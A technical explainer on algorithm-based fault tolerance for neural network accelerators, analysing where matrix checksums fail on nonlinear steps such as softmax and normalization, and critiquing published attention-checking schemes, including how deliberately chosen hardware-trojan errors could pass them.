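# Checking the Operations That Matrix Checksums Miss in Neural Network Hardware

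## What a matrix checksum verifies and where it stops

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and the accelerators that run these networks, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), have special circuits for it. Occasionally a circuit returns a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The cause can be a particle strike that flips a bit, an aging transistor or, in principle, deliberate tampering with the circuit.

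Running everything twice and comparing the results (duplication) catches many such errors but roughly doubles the computation. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which dates from 1984, checks matrix multiplication with far less extra computation. It verifies a mathematical relation, usually between sums, that a correct result must satisfy. Between matrix multiplications, a network also normalizes its numbers, passes them through activation functions, turns scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, rounds values into smaller formats, moves data around in memory and, in training, updates its weights. The relation behind the matrix check does not hold for many of these steps, so they need their own checks or go unchecked.

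### The checksum relation

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, showed that the sums of a matrix product follow from sums of the two matrices that went into it. Let C = AB, and let e be a column of ones. Multiplying by e on the right adds up each row of a matrix, and multiplying by its transpose eᵀ on the left adds up each column. Then

eᵀCe = eᵀ(AB)e = (eᵀA)(Be).

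The left side is the sum of every element of C. The right side is the dot product of the column sums of A and the row sums of B, which can be computed without C. A sum used to check a result in this way is called a checksum.

For A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the column sums of A are [4, 6] and the row sums of B are [11, 15]. Their dot product is 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134. The elements of the product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]] also add up to 134. If a faulty multiplier changed the 22 to 23, the elements would add up to 135, and the check would detect the error because the two totals differ.

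A single total misses errors that cancel, such as +1 in one entry of C and −1 in another. Huang and Abraham therefore appended the column sums to A as an extra row and the row sums to B as an extra column, then multiplied the enlarged matrices. The result contains C together with a predicted sum for every row (41 and 93 here) and every column (62 and 72). With the wrong 23, the first row and the second column don't match their predicted sums, so the error must be in the entry where they cross, and the size of the mismatch is the correction needed.

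They also proved that any two valid matrices of this enlarged kind differ in at least four elements. In exact arithmetic, the check therefore always detects errors in up to three elements, but it can miss errors in four. For example, adding 1 to the 19 and the 50 and subtracting 1 from the 22 and the 43 makes every element of C wrong but leaves every row and column with its predicted sum. A blind spot of a check is a set of wrong results that still satisfies it.

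The method is appealing because it adds little computation. *FT-BLAS* (2021), which describes a fault-tolerant linear-algebra library, reports that checking the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n² operations, while the multiplication itself takes on the order of n³. For n = 4,096, the single-total check takes about 50 million additions, compared with 69 billion multiply-adds for the multiplication. Measured overheads are higher than these counts suggest, presumably because a real program also has to fetch and compare the extra values. In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) report an average overhead of 11.98% on Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

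### Weighted checksums

Row sums alone can locate an error if each row has both a plain sum and a weighted sum. Gao and colleagues use the common weights 1, 2, 3 and so on for the elements of a row. If only element j is wrong, by an amount δ, the plain sum differs from its predicted value by δ and the weighted sum differs by jδ, so dividing the second difference by the first gives j.

With its error, the first row of C is [19, 23]. The plain sum is 42 instead of the predicted 41, and the weighted sum is 19 + 2 × 23 = 65 instead of the predicted 63. The mismatches are 1 and 2. Their ratio is 2, so the error is in the second element, and subtracting 1 from that element repairs the row.

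This recipe assumes at most one error per row at each check, and it can do harm when the assumption fails. Suppose a row of three elements has errors of +1, 0 and +1. The mismatches are 2 and 4, the ratio again points to the second element, and the "correction" subtracts 2 from the only value that was right. The row now has errors of +1, −2 and +1, and both its sums match their predictions. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) makes this less likely by checking during the multiplication, after each partial update, so that one correction per update is possible instead of one for the whole product. (GEMM, for general matrix multiplication, is the usual name for the operation in this literature.)

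### Tolerance

The sums above were exact, but floating-point arithmetic rounds after nearly every operation. The two sides of the relation combine the same numbers in different orders, so they disagree slightly even on healthy hardware. The check therefore needs a tolerance, which is the largest mismatch it accepts. Huang and Abraham recognized this but did not include the numerical analysis in their paper. The problem grows with matrix size. In *Algorithm-based fault tolerance for floating-point operations in massively parallel systems*, Rexford and Jha (1992) argued that existing schemes did not scale well to floating-point work on large systems, and proposed encoding a matrix in separate partitions.

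Gao and colleagues measured how large the harmless mismatch is. On an Ascend 910B, they recommend allowing a relative difference of 8 × 10⁻³ for BF16 and 1 × 10⁻³ for FP16, both 16-bit formats. For 32-bit numbers, the figure is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ at a matrix size of 1,024 and grows with the square root of the size. A BF16 row that sums to 1,000 can therefore differ from its predicted sum by as much as 8 with nothing wrong.

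Most of that slack comes from rounding the finished result to 16 bits. The accelerator first accumulates the product in 32-bit precision, and a check before the rounding can use a tolerance of about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times tighter. This earlier check requires changing the program that performs the multiplication, because the 32-bit values never reach main memory.

The checksum comparison needs a threshold that allows for rounding. Worst-case mathematical bounds are 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the rounding that actually occurs, so using them as thresholds lets most errors through. The V-ABFT method estimates a threshold from the maximum, minimum and mean of the matrix rows. Its thresholds are 7 to 20 times the actual rounding for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and 48 to 158 times for BF16. In BF16 tests it caught every flip in the top five exponent bits, which change a number most. Smaller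 errors can fall below the threshold and pass, by design. Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so networks that run on small integers need no threshold.

### Where the relation breaks

Matrix checksums depend on linearity, which means that applying an operation to each number and adding the results gives the same answer as adding the numbers first and then applying the operation. Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform are both linear, which is why *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, by Turmon, Granat and colleagues, could use checksum tests for both. Activation functions are not linear. ReLU, the simplest of them, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to [3, −1] gives [3, 0], which sums to 3, but adding the inputs first gives 2, and ReLU of 2 is 2.

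No formula can predict ReLU's output checksum from its input checksum alone. The inputs [3, −1] and [2, 0] both sum to 2, but their ReLU outputs sum to 3 and 2, respectively. A checker therefore needs the individual elements, and processing each of them more or less repeats the operation.

A matrix check verifies that C is the product of A and B, but not that A was correct, so the check on the next multiplication does not catch an error in the ReLU that produced its input. Suppose the hardware returns [3, 5] where ReLU should have given [3, 0]. The next multiplication and its checksums both start from [3, 5], so the two sides of the check match.

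### One transformer layer and one training step

Large language models are stacks of near-identical transformer layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which a token (a word or a piece of one) gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The table below lists the steps of a common current design in the order they run. It combines the kernels (GPU programs) profiled in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) with the non-matrix steps listed in *RPEG* (2026) and *PipeWeave* (2026).

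| Step | What it does | Kind of operation |
|---|---|---|
| RMS normalization | Divides a token's numbers by their root mean square, then applies learned scale factors | Linear given one scalar per token |
| Query, key and value projections | Matrix products with the weights | Linear |
| Position embedding | Rotates pairs of numbers by angles that depend on the token's position | Linear |
| Reshaping and cache writes | Stores keys and values for later tokens | Data movement |
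| Attention scores | Multiplies queries by keys and rescales | Linear |
| Softmax | Exponentiates the scores, then divides by their total | Exponential: nonlinear. Division: linear given one scalar per row |
| Weighted sum of values | Matrix product | Linear |
| Output projection and residual addition | Matrix product, then adds the earlier input back | Linear |
| Second RMS normalization | As above | Linear given one scalar per token |
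| Gate and up projections | Two matrix products | Linear |
| SiLU and multiply | Applies a smooth activation function to one result and multiplies it by the other, element by element | Nonlinear |
| Down projection and residual addition | Matrix product, then adds the earlier input back | Linear |
| Rounding to a smaller format, after many steps | Replaces each value with the nearest one the format allows | Nonlinear |

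Here, a step is "linear" if a checksum relation holds for it. The attention score step is linear in this sense even though both of the matrices it multiplies are newly computed, because the relation holds for any two matrices.

In the normalization rows, a checksum can verify the rescaling once the root mean square is given. But computing the root mean square involves squaring and a square root, which are nonlinear. If the check reuses the root mean square from the computation, that value is a shared intermediate, and an error in it can alter both sides of the comparison equally and leave no mismatch.

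A few checksum scalars cannot verify the elementwise multiplication after SiLU, because predicting the correct sum of its output requires all the elements of both input tensors. For example, multiplying [1, 2] by [3, 4] element by element gives [3, 8], which sums to 11, whereas the sums of the inputs, 3 and 7, multiply to 21.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores many alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that Siavashi and colleagues profiled, uses 8 of 128 blocks for each token. The scores come from a matrix product, which a checksum can cover. The router then picks the top 8 by comparing scores, and matrix checksums miss a wrong pick because every later multiplication is still arithmetically correct.

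After this forward pass, a training step computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. For language models, the loss involves another softmax and a logarithm, both nonlinear. The backward pass then computes gradients, which describe how the loss would change with each weight. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) explains that a layer with weights needs two gradients, one for its input and one for its weights. For a matrix product, both gradients are also matrix products, so checksums apply to them.

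The backward step for an activation function multiplies the incoming gradient by the function's derivative at each element. For the sigmoid function σ, the derivative is σ(1 − σ) (Hu, 2026, *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*). Software can save σ from the forward pass or recompute it. If it saves σ, one wrong value affects both passes.

Adding gradients across batches and devices is linear. Clipping, which shrinks a gradient whose length exceeds a limit, is linear once that length is fixed. The optimizer, which turns gradients into new weights, is usually nonlinear. For example, the widely used Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. *Chopper* (2025), a profile of language-model training on GPUs, found that gradient accumulation and the optimizer step take the same time across batch sizes and sequence lengths, because the number of weights does not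 change.

### Shares of arithmetic and running time

Ivanov and colleagues profiled the training of one layer of BERT-large, an early transformer, on NVIDIA's V100 GPU. Matrix products made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61.0% of the running time. The other 0.20% of the arithmetic took 39.0% of the time. Softmax and normalization accounted for 0.17% of the arithmetic and 25.5% of the time, and elementwise operations for 0.03% and 13.5%. These operations take a disproportionate share of the time because they fetch each number from memory, do very little arithmetic on it and write it back.

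Measurements published since that 2020 figure vary a lot. *Understanding the Performance Horizon of the Latest ML Workloads with NonGEMM Workloads* (Karami, Kao and Kwon, 2024) reports that non-matrix operations took between 11.3% and 73.6% of inference time on average across a range of language and vision models and hardware. They still took 15% to 48% after operator fusion, which combines several steps into one kernel to reduce memory traffic.

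*Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports timings for GPT-2, a small language model, on a Blackwell GPU, the NVIDIA generation after Hopper. In 32-bit arithmetic, the matrix kernels outside attention took 6,401 of 7,313 microseconds, or 87.5%. In BF16 on the chip's matrix circuits, they took 2,695 of 4,161 microseconds, or about 65%. The time spent on all other operations increased, largely because the change of format added conversion steps.

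For larger models, the share of time spent on dense matrix products depends on how many requests the GPU serves at once. Siavashi and colleagues measured text generation by Llama-3-8B on an H100, with a context of about 8,000 tokens. With one request at a time, dense matrix products took 80.5% of the time and attention took 9.8%. With 32 requests, the figures were 58.2% and 32.7%. Attention here is one fused kernel containing two matrix products as well as softmax, so these figures do not give an exact share for non-matrix operations.

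At the high end, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports a training step of DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend hardware in which non-matrix operators took 66.7% of task duration and matrix-like ones 33.3%. Much of that step ran as long sequences of small unfused operators, so the split reflects the implementation more than the model. Data movement alone can also take much of the time. In *AgenticCANN*'s (2026) profile of a one-billion-parameter model on Ascend, the embedding layer accounted for 44.5% of latency, mostly from memory-bound lookups, and normalization accounted for another 11%.

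Hardware trends explain some of the growth. Hu points out that Blackwell sped up matrix circuits much more than the units that compute exponentials. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes softmax as the bottleneck in attention once the surrounding matrix products get faster. In three of Hu's four tests, replacing activation functions with short polynomials raised full training-step throughput by 2.7% to 8.0%. The trend may not last, because NVIDIA says its next generation, Rubin, doubles matrix throughput per clock but quadruples the rate of 16-bit exponentials.

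The gap between the two shares affects the overhead of checking more than either share alone. Repeating 0.2% of the arithmetic takes almost no extra time while the numbers are still on the chip, but repeating the operation as a separate kernel that accesses memory again could add most of that 39% again. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional way to check attention, which uses checksums for the matrix products and duplication for the nonlinear steps, and attributes its high overhead to extra kernel launches and redundant memory access.

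### Random faults and chosen errors

Engineers designed most of these checks to catch accidental faults, whereas a hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. The trojan's trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a rare input pattern or a certain count of operations, and its payload is the change it then makes to the output. Until the trigger fires, the chip can behave normally and pass its factory tests. Researchers have built such trojans for neural-network accelerators.

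The rate at which a matrix checksum detects random bit flips does not show how well it would detect a trojan. Huang and Abraham calculated that, for a 20-by-20 matrix with its checksums, the full check catches at least 99.99995% of randomly generated errors even when a single faulty processor computes everything. The calculation assumes that errors in a row cancel by chance at most half the time, and they would have to cancel in all 21 rows to escape detection. An attacker who knows the check can choose errors that always cancel. The four-element pattern of +1 and −1 described earlier does this at any matrix size, so the check never detects it. Allowing a tolerance for small errors raises the same problem. Gao and colleagues reasonably give priority to large exponent errors, since networks typically absorb small random ones as noise, but an attacker could keep every change below the threshold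 and choose changes that push the output in a useful direction.

Secret random weights would help with the matrix products. If the checker drew them only after the result existed, the attacker could not arrange in advance for the errors to cancel, although errors below the tolerance would still pass. A payload that alters four outputs in a coordinated way also needs more circuitry than one that alters a single value. In an unchecked activation function, one wrong value is enough, and the next matrix checksum will treat it as a correct input.

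## Softmax and fused attention

In attention, softmax turns the scores from the first matrix product into the weights that the second product uses to average the value vectors. As with ReLU, the checksum on the next product cannot detect an error in softmax.

### How kernels compute softmax

For one token's row of scores s₁ to sₙ, softmax computes

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For the scores [2, 1, 0, 0], the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, and their total is 12.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, after rounding.

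Exponentials can be too large for small number formats. The largest FP16 number is 65,504, and e¹² exceeds it. Programs therefore subtract the row's largest score from every score first. *CIMple* (2026), which describes an attention accelerator, calls this variant safe softmax. The example row becomes [0, −1, −2, −2], with exponentials of 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14 and a row sum of 1.64. The weights stay the same because the subtraction divides each weight's numerator and denominator by the same number.

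A direct implementation has to find the maximum before it can compute the first exponential, so it must store the whole row of scores or compute it twice. FlashAttention, a widely used fused attention kernel, avoids this by keeping a running maximum m, a running row sum ℓ and a running output o. When a new score s arrives with its value vector v, the kernel updates all three:

m_new = max(m, s)

ℓ_new = ℓ × exp(m − m_new) + exp(s − m_new)

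o_new = o × exp(m − m_new) + v × exp(s − m_new)

The factor exp(m − m_new) rescales the earlier totals whenever a larger score arrives. If the example scores arrive in the order 0, 0, 2, 1, the first two give m = 0 and ℓ = 2. The score of 2 raises m to 2, which reduces the old sum to 0.27, and then adds 1 to it. The last score adds 0.37, so the row sum is again 1.64. The kernel then divides o by ℓ. Real kernels apply the same arithmetic to a block of scores at a time.

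Fusion saves memory traffic by keeping the scores and weights out of main memory, but this also prevents a separate checking program from reading them. Either the check has to run inside the kernel, or the kernel has to be split into separate steps again. A single fault in the running values m or ℓ can also affect more of the output, since each value is used for a whole row.

### Checks around softmax

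Softmax limits the numerical damage a wrong score can do. As long as the numbers stay finite, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) injected random bit flips into the multiplications and additions of four image-recognition transformers and measured how much accuracy each model regained when one part alone was free of faults. Protecting the matrix products in the feed-forward part helped most, while protecting those in attention helped much less. They attribute the smaller gain in attention mainly to the bounded output of softmax. Faults in softmax and the activation function still had a visible effect on accuracy, although the two make up a small fraction of the operations.

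The same bounds allow a range check that needs only comparisons. Xue and colleagues set any softmax output outside 0 to 1 to zero. If a fault turns the weight of 0.61 in the example into 610, the check replaces it with 0, so the most relevant token disappears from the average and the remaining weights add up to only 0.39. The result is still wrong, but far less so than with a weight of 610. The check misses any wrong weight between 0 and 1. With this kind of protection alone, three of the four models dropped to nearly zero accuracy at a bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, probably because the matrix products contain many more operations and had no protection. Combined with matrix checksums, it mostly restored accuracy even where unprotected models had lost more than 50%.

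Infinities are an exception to the bounding effect. If a score is infinite, subtracting the row maximum gives infinity minus infinity, which is NaN ("not a number"), and the row sum spreads the NaN to every weight in the row. One infinity in the query matrix ruins one row of weights, while one in the key matrix ruins every row because it puts an infinite score in each.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) built the checks in *ATTNChecker* around these extreme values. They injected single errors into attention's matrix products while fine-tuning four language models, and counted how often the loss became NaN, after which training cannot continue. An infinity in the queries made the loss NaN in 91.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A huge but finite value did so in 10.3% to 54.0% of cases when it was in the queries, and in 0.2% to 11.2% when it was in the scores. They concentrated on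 infinities, NaNs and values above about 10¹⁰ because earlier research had found that training usually recovers from small errors.

The low figure for huge scores is a poor measure of harm. Softmax gives a token with a huge score nearly all of the weight. The resulting row favors the wrong token but is still a valid set of weights, so nothing looks broken and training continues.

Ordinary checksums can detect an infinity but not locate it. The usual method locates an error by dividing the weighted checksum mismatch by the unweighted one, but an infinity in the row makes the quotient infinite or NaN. ATTNChecker instead searches the row or column for the extreme value, then reconstructs the correct value from the other elements and the checksum.

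It arranges its checks in three groups:

- The first group carries a checksum of the layer's input through the query and key projections and the score product.
- The second covers the value projection and the product of the weights and the values.
- The third covers the output projection.

Softmax falls between the first two groups. The score checksum cannot pass through it, so ATTNChecker computes a new checksum from the weights softmax produces. The new checksum therefore matches those weights even if they are wrong.

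In tests covering about 5,000 positions in each matrix, ATTNChecker detected and corrected every injected error. It added about 11% to the running time of attention and 7% to that of a training step. All of these errors were in the outputs of matrix products, so the tests did not cover faults inside softmax. Liang and colleagues chose the matrix products because they account for 99.3% to 99.7% of the work in attention in their four models.

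Some newer schemes also check only matrix products. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reduces the overhead of checking inference by applying checksums only to matrix products whose output is no wider than their input. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) runs the main matrix products on low-voltage circuits that detect their own errors, and assumes that softmax and the other supporting operations run on separate, fault-free hardware.

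### A product check for the exponentials

Dai and colleagues use a relation that does carry through the exponential. Since exp(a) × exp(b) = exp(a + b), the sum of a group of scores predicts the product of their exponentials. For n scores with sum T in a row with maximum m,

exp(s₁ − m) × … × exp(sₙ − m) = exp(T − nm).

The left side uses the exponentials that go into the output. On the right side, T comes from the checksum of the score product, which the kernel computes from summed columns of the key matrix rather than from the individual scores. One comparison therefore checks the score product, the subtraction and the exponential.

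In the example, T = 3, n = 4 and m = 2, so the right side is exp(−5) = 0.0067. The four exponentials multiply to the same number. If the hardware returned 0.5 for the second exponential instead of 0.37, the product would be 0.0092 and the check would detect the error. In the actual kernel, each group contains every eighth score of a block. NVIDIA's matrix circuits leave those scores in the same GPU thread, so threads don't have to exchange data to compute the checksum.

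The product check misses any set of errors that multiply to 1, such as doubling one exponential and halving another in the same group. It also misses a swap of two exponentials. If the first and third tokens' exponentials trade places, the row becomes 0.14, 0.37, 1 and 0.14. Its product and sum are unchanged, but the largest weight now belongs to the wrong token. A random bit flip is very unlikely to do this, but a trojan could do it deliberately.

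Very small products also weaken the check. After the subtraction, no exponential exceeds 1, so the product of several can be tiny. If eight scores each lie 15 below the maximum, the product of their exponentials is e⁻¹²⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Both sides of the check are then zero, so they match even if some of the exponentials are wrong. Masking has a similar effect. Language models hide later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero. A single masked token makes both sides zero unless the program leaves masked tokens out of the product.

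Whether the tolerance is absolute or relative matters for the same reason. The printed algorithm compares the absolute difference between the two sides with a threshold, while the reported experiments use a relative threshold of 7 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose eight scores each lie 3 below the maximum, so that the product of their exponentials is 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹. If one exponential came out as 1 instead of 0.05, the product would be 20 times too large, but the absolute difference would still be under 10⁻⁹. An absolute threshold of 7 × 10⁻⁶ would therefore miss an error that a relative threshold of the same size would catch.

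Dai and colleagues report that, with the relative threshold, the check detected about 97.2% of faults and had a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. The practical effect of that rate depends on how they counted false alarms. If the rate applies to every row of scores, a GPT-2 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads would raise about 4,350 false alarms while processing 512 tokens, and the kernel would have to respond to each of them.

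Rounding probably caused those alarms, but the threshold of 7 × 10⁻⁶ is hard to explain. Dai and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.48 for their matrix checks in half precision, because rounding alone caused mismatches of up to about 0.4. An error of 0.4 in the sum of scores T would, after exponentiation, change the predicted product by 49%, far more than 7 × 10⁻⁶. Presumably the two thresholds come from data of very different scale.

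### The row maximum

Dai and colleagues leave the row maximum without a check of its own, on the grounds that an error in it cancels. If the search returns m′ instead of m, then

exp(sᵢ − m′) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m′) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

because m′ contributes the same factor to the top and the bottom. This is the same reason that subtracting the correct maximum does no harm.

The algebra is right as long as the numbers fit their format. The exponentials overflow if the maximum is much too low. If it is much too high, they all underflow to zero, and the final division is zero by zero.

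The argument also depends on the kernel using the same wrong maximum throughout the row. A fused kernel may not do so, because it holds the maximum in a register between blocks. Suppose the first block contains the scores [2, 1] and the second [0, 0]. After the first block, m is 2 and ℓ is 1.37. A fault then changes the stored maximum from 2 to 0. The second block's own maximum is also 0, so the kernel does not rescale the old total. It then adds exp(0 − 0) = 1 for each of the two new scores instead of 0.14. The final weights are 0.30, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.30 instead of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

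The product check does not detect this, because both of its sides subtract the same wrong maximum. The row sum of 3.37 is plausible for four tokens. The output's checksum is rescaled the same way as the output, so it matches too.

### The range check on the row sum

The kernel checks only that the row sum falls within a range. Softmax subtracts the row maximum before exponentiating, so no term exceeds 1 and the sum of n terms cannot exceed n. For the lower limit, the kernel adds up the largest term of each block. The true sum cannot be smaller, because every block contributes at least its largest term.

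For the blocks [2, 1] and [0, 0], the block maxima are 2 and 0. The lower limit is exp(2 − 2) + exp(0 − 2) = 1.14, the upper limit is 4, and the true row sum is 1.64. Any wrong sum between 1.14 and 4 passes the check. The kernel divides the output by the row sum, so the output can be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.44 times its correct value.

The range becomes much wider for long rows. In a row of 16,384 tokens where one token has nearly all the weight, the true sum is close to 1 but the upper limit is 16,384, so an error within the range could shrink the output to almost nothing. The true sum can exceed the lower limit by at most a factor of the block size, because each block's largest term is at least as large as its average term. With blocks of 64 tokens, an error within the range could make the output up to 64 times too large.

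Dai and colleagues accept a loose check here because a wrong row sum scales every weight in the row equally, so the token with the most weight still has the most. With their method, most of the remaining errors were between 0 and 0.02, compared with a spread of 0 to 0.15 for a range check on the finished weights alone. Those figures are for random faults. An attacker who controlled the row sum could scale a token's attention output up or down without leaving the permitted range, and that output feeds the rest of the network.

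The response to an alarm can also cause errors. To avoid repeating the calculation, the optimized kernel replaces an out-of-range sum with the lower limit. In the example, it would divide the row by 1.14 instead of 1.64, making the output 44% too large.

The replacement can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. Suppose the search for the maximum returns 0 instead of 2 in the first block. All the exponentials are e² times larger and the row sum is 12.11. Dividing by that sum would still give the right answer, as the cancellation argument predicts. But 12.11 is above the upper limit of 4, so the kernel replaces it with the lower limit, which it computes as 2 from the maxima it has, 0 and 0. Dividing by 2 makes the output six times too large.

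The printed algorithm could also mislead readers because it uses the same symbol for the maximum of a block and the running maximum. The lower limit is valid only for block maxima. With running maxima, the limit would be 2 for the example row, and the check would reject the correct sum of 1.64.

The final checksum on the attention output does not catch a wrong row sum, because the kernel divides both the output and its checksum by the same row sum, ℓ. In principle, the kernel could check the row sum by adding a column of ones to the value matrix. The second matrix product would then compute the row sum again on different circuits, and the kernel could compare the two results. This comparison would not reveal a wrong exponential, because both sums would include it.

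These approximations take less time than duplicating softmax. On an NVIDIA A100, protecting softmax with the product and range checks added 14.3% to attention's running time for medium-sized models and 13.6% for large ones, while duplicating it inside the same fused kernel added 62.5% and 30.6%. The complete scheme, including the checks on both matrix products, added 13.9% on average after Dai and colleagues merged several checks into one. It ran 3.69 to 7.56 times as fast as protected attention split into separate kernels, which ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens.

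### A single checksum for attention

Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) propose a simpler check, Flash-ABFT, in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*. They describe it as one checksum for the entire attention operation, including softmax.

The derivation starts from the output for a single query, which is the weighted average of the value vectors:

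o = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / ℓ,

where wₖ is the exponential of score k and ℓ is the row sum. Now add up the elements of o. Adding up the elements of a weighted average is the same as averaging the element sums, so if rₖ is the sum of the elements of vₖ, then

sum of the elements of o = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / ℓ.

The right side is the predicted checksum for this query. Adding the predictions for all queries gives one number to compare with the sum of the whole output matrix.

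The prediction has the same form as the output, with the single number rₖ in place of the vector vₖ. An accelerator can therefore append rₖ to each value vector as an extra element and process it with the existing circuits. For a design with 128-element vectors, Titopoulos and colleagues report 5.3% more chip area and less than 1.9% more energy. Averaged over their two versions, the increases are 4.55% in area and 1.53% in power, not counting memory.

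The relation is correct, but it holds for any weights wₖ and any row sum ℓ, even if wₖ is not the exponential of the right score or ℓ is not the sum of the wₖ. In the printed algorithm, the output and the prediction use the same scores, exponentials, running maximum and row sum, so an error in any of them changes both sides of the relation equally.

The table shows this for the scores [2, 1, 0, 0] and the value vectors [1, 2], [3, 0], [0, 1] and [2, 2], whose elements sum to 3, 3, 1 and 4.

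| Error | Output | Sum of output | Predicted sum | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [1.45, 1.47] | 2.92 | 2.92 | – |
| Second score is 2 instead of 1 | [1.88, 1.06] | 2.94 | 2.94 | No |
| Third exponential is 1 instead of 0.14 | [0.95, 1.31] | 2.26 | 2.26 | No |
| Row sum is 1.14 instead of 1.64 | [2.08, 2.11] | 4.19 | 4.19 | No |
| Stored maximum falls from 2 to 0 after the second token | [1.22, 1.48] | 2.70 | 2.70 | No |
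| First output element is 1 too large | [2.45, 1.47] | 3.92 | 2.92 | Yes |

The single check verifies the weighted sum of the values and the division of the individual output elements, but not the score product, the exponentials or the row sum. An ordinary pair of matrix checksums would at least cover the score product. The product check of Dai and colleagues also covers it, because its prediction comes from a checksum of the keys and not from the scores.

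The hardware could avoid the problem if the checker computed its own exponentials and row sums, but the description of the architecture suggests that the checker shares them with the main computation. One adder forms the element sums of the value vectors, and the "enhanced output logic" accumulates the checksum along with the output. The equations confirm this, because the checksum appears in them as one more element of the output vector, multiplied by the same exponential. The small area overhead also depends on this sharing.

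### What the reported detection rates leave open

Titopoulos and colleagues tested the design on the first attention layers of four language models, with 10,000 fault injections. They report that the check detected 96.94% to 98.87% of single bit flips and missed 0.3% to 0.51%. Another 0.62% to 2.66% caused false alarms, in which the flip hit the checking circuit and the output was correct.

These rates do not fit the printed algorithm. The flips hit randomly chosen registers, including those that hold the query vectors, the maximum and the row sum. A flipped bit in a query vector changes that query's scores, but both sides of the check use those scores, so the two sides should still match.

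A rough count of register bits shows how many flips this affects. The accelerator uses 16-bit numbers and 64-bit checksum accumulators. If the registers for each query hold a query vector, an output vector, a maximum, a row sum and one checksum in those formats, the query vector accounts for 48% to 49% of the bits. By the same count, 3.0%, 2.0%, 1.5% and 0.8% of flips should hit the checksum for the four vector sizes. The reported false-alarm rates are 2.66%, 1.99%, 1.25% and 0.62%, so the count seems about right. Nearly half of all flips should then have landed in the query vectors, where the check cannot detect them, yet at most 0.51% of all flips went undetected.

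The choice of reference value may explain this. A fault counted as detected if the predicted checksum differed from the "true output checksum" by more than 10⁻⁶. If "true" means the checksum of a fault-free run, a flipped query bit would produce a difference. A simulation can provide that reference, but a chip in use has only the output it has just computed.

The small tolerance of 10⁻⁶ supports this reading. The accelerator's arithmetic uses BF16, for which Gao and colleagues recommended allowing a relative difference of 8 × 10⁻³ on a different chip. Rounding should often make a BF16 output differ from a 64-bit prediction by well over 10⁻⁶, whereas two simulated runs of the same calculation agree exactly unless a fault occurs. Titopoulos and colleagues do not settle the question, so the check's detection rate in a working chip is unknown.

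They attribute the undetected faults to rounding and to flips that produced NaN. The NaN faults should be easy to catch. In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN is never greater than, less than or equal to any number, so a rule that raises an alarm when the difference exceeds the tolerance misses these faults. A rule that raises an alarm unless the difference is within the tolerance would catch them.

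### Recomputing attention

A check can avoid shared intermediates by recomputing the scores and weights from the inputs. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) does this for recorded hardware benchmarks. Its verifier recomputes the scores and weights in 32-bit arithmetic, checks that each row of weights sums to 1, and compares the resulting output with the recorded one.

The row total is a weak test by itself, although the paper treats it as the test that secures softmax. Any positive numbers divided by their own total add up to 1, even if they came from the wrong scores, so the row with two swapped weights would pass. The comparison with the recomputed output provides most of the protection.

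It also catches errors that are identical on every run, which simple repetition misses. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* injected such an error, and running the same computation twice showed no difference. The recomputed attention output, however, differed from the recorded one by 0.222, compared with about 0.002 for a healthy run. A trojan that always responds to the same input in the same way would also produce identical errors, so the second computation should use different hardware or at least a different method.

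Recomputing everything during training requires too much computation, and partial schemes leave softmax unprotected. *TrainSDC* (2026) repeats the computations on the query and key path and adds a second test elsewhere in the layer. Repeating the computations detected every fault injected directly into the targets it protects. Across all injected faults, the combined scheme detected 71.22% in a Llama model with about one billion parameters and 62.86% in a smaller Qwen model. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

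Those overall rates depend on how much data the fault corrupted. In the Llama model, the scheme detected 43.42% of faults that changed 10 elements and 86.35% of those that changed 100,000. But corrupting more of the attention weights or scores did not make the error easier to detect. Of the 797 missed faults in the two models, 135 were in the weights, with 45 at each of the three sizes tested, and 96 were in the scores, with 32 at each size. This is consistent with the way softmax and averaging hide errors from checks later in the layer.

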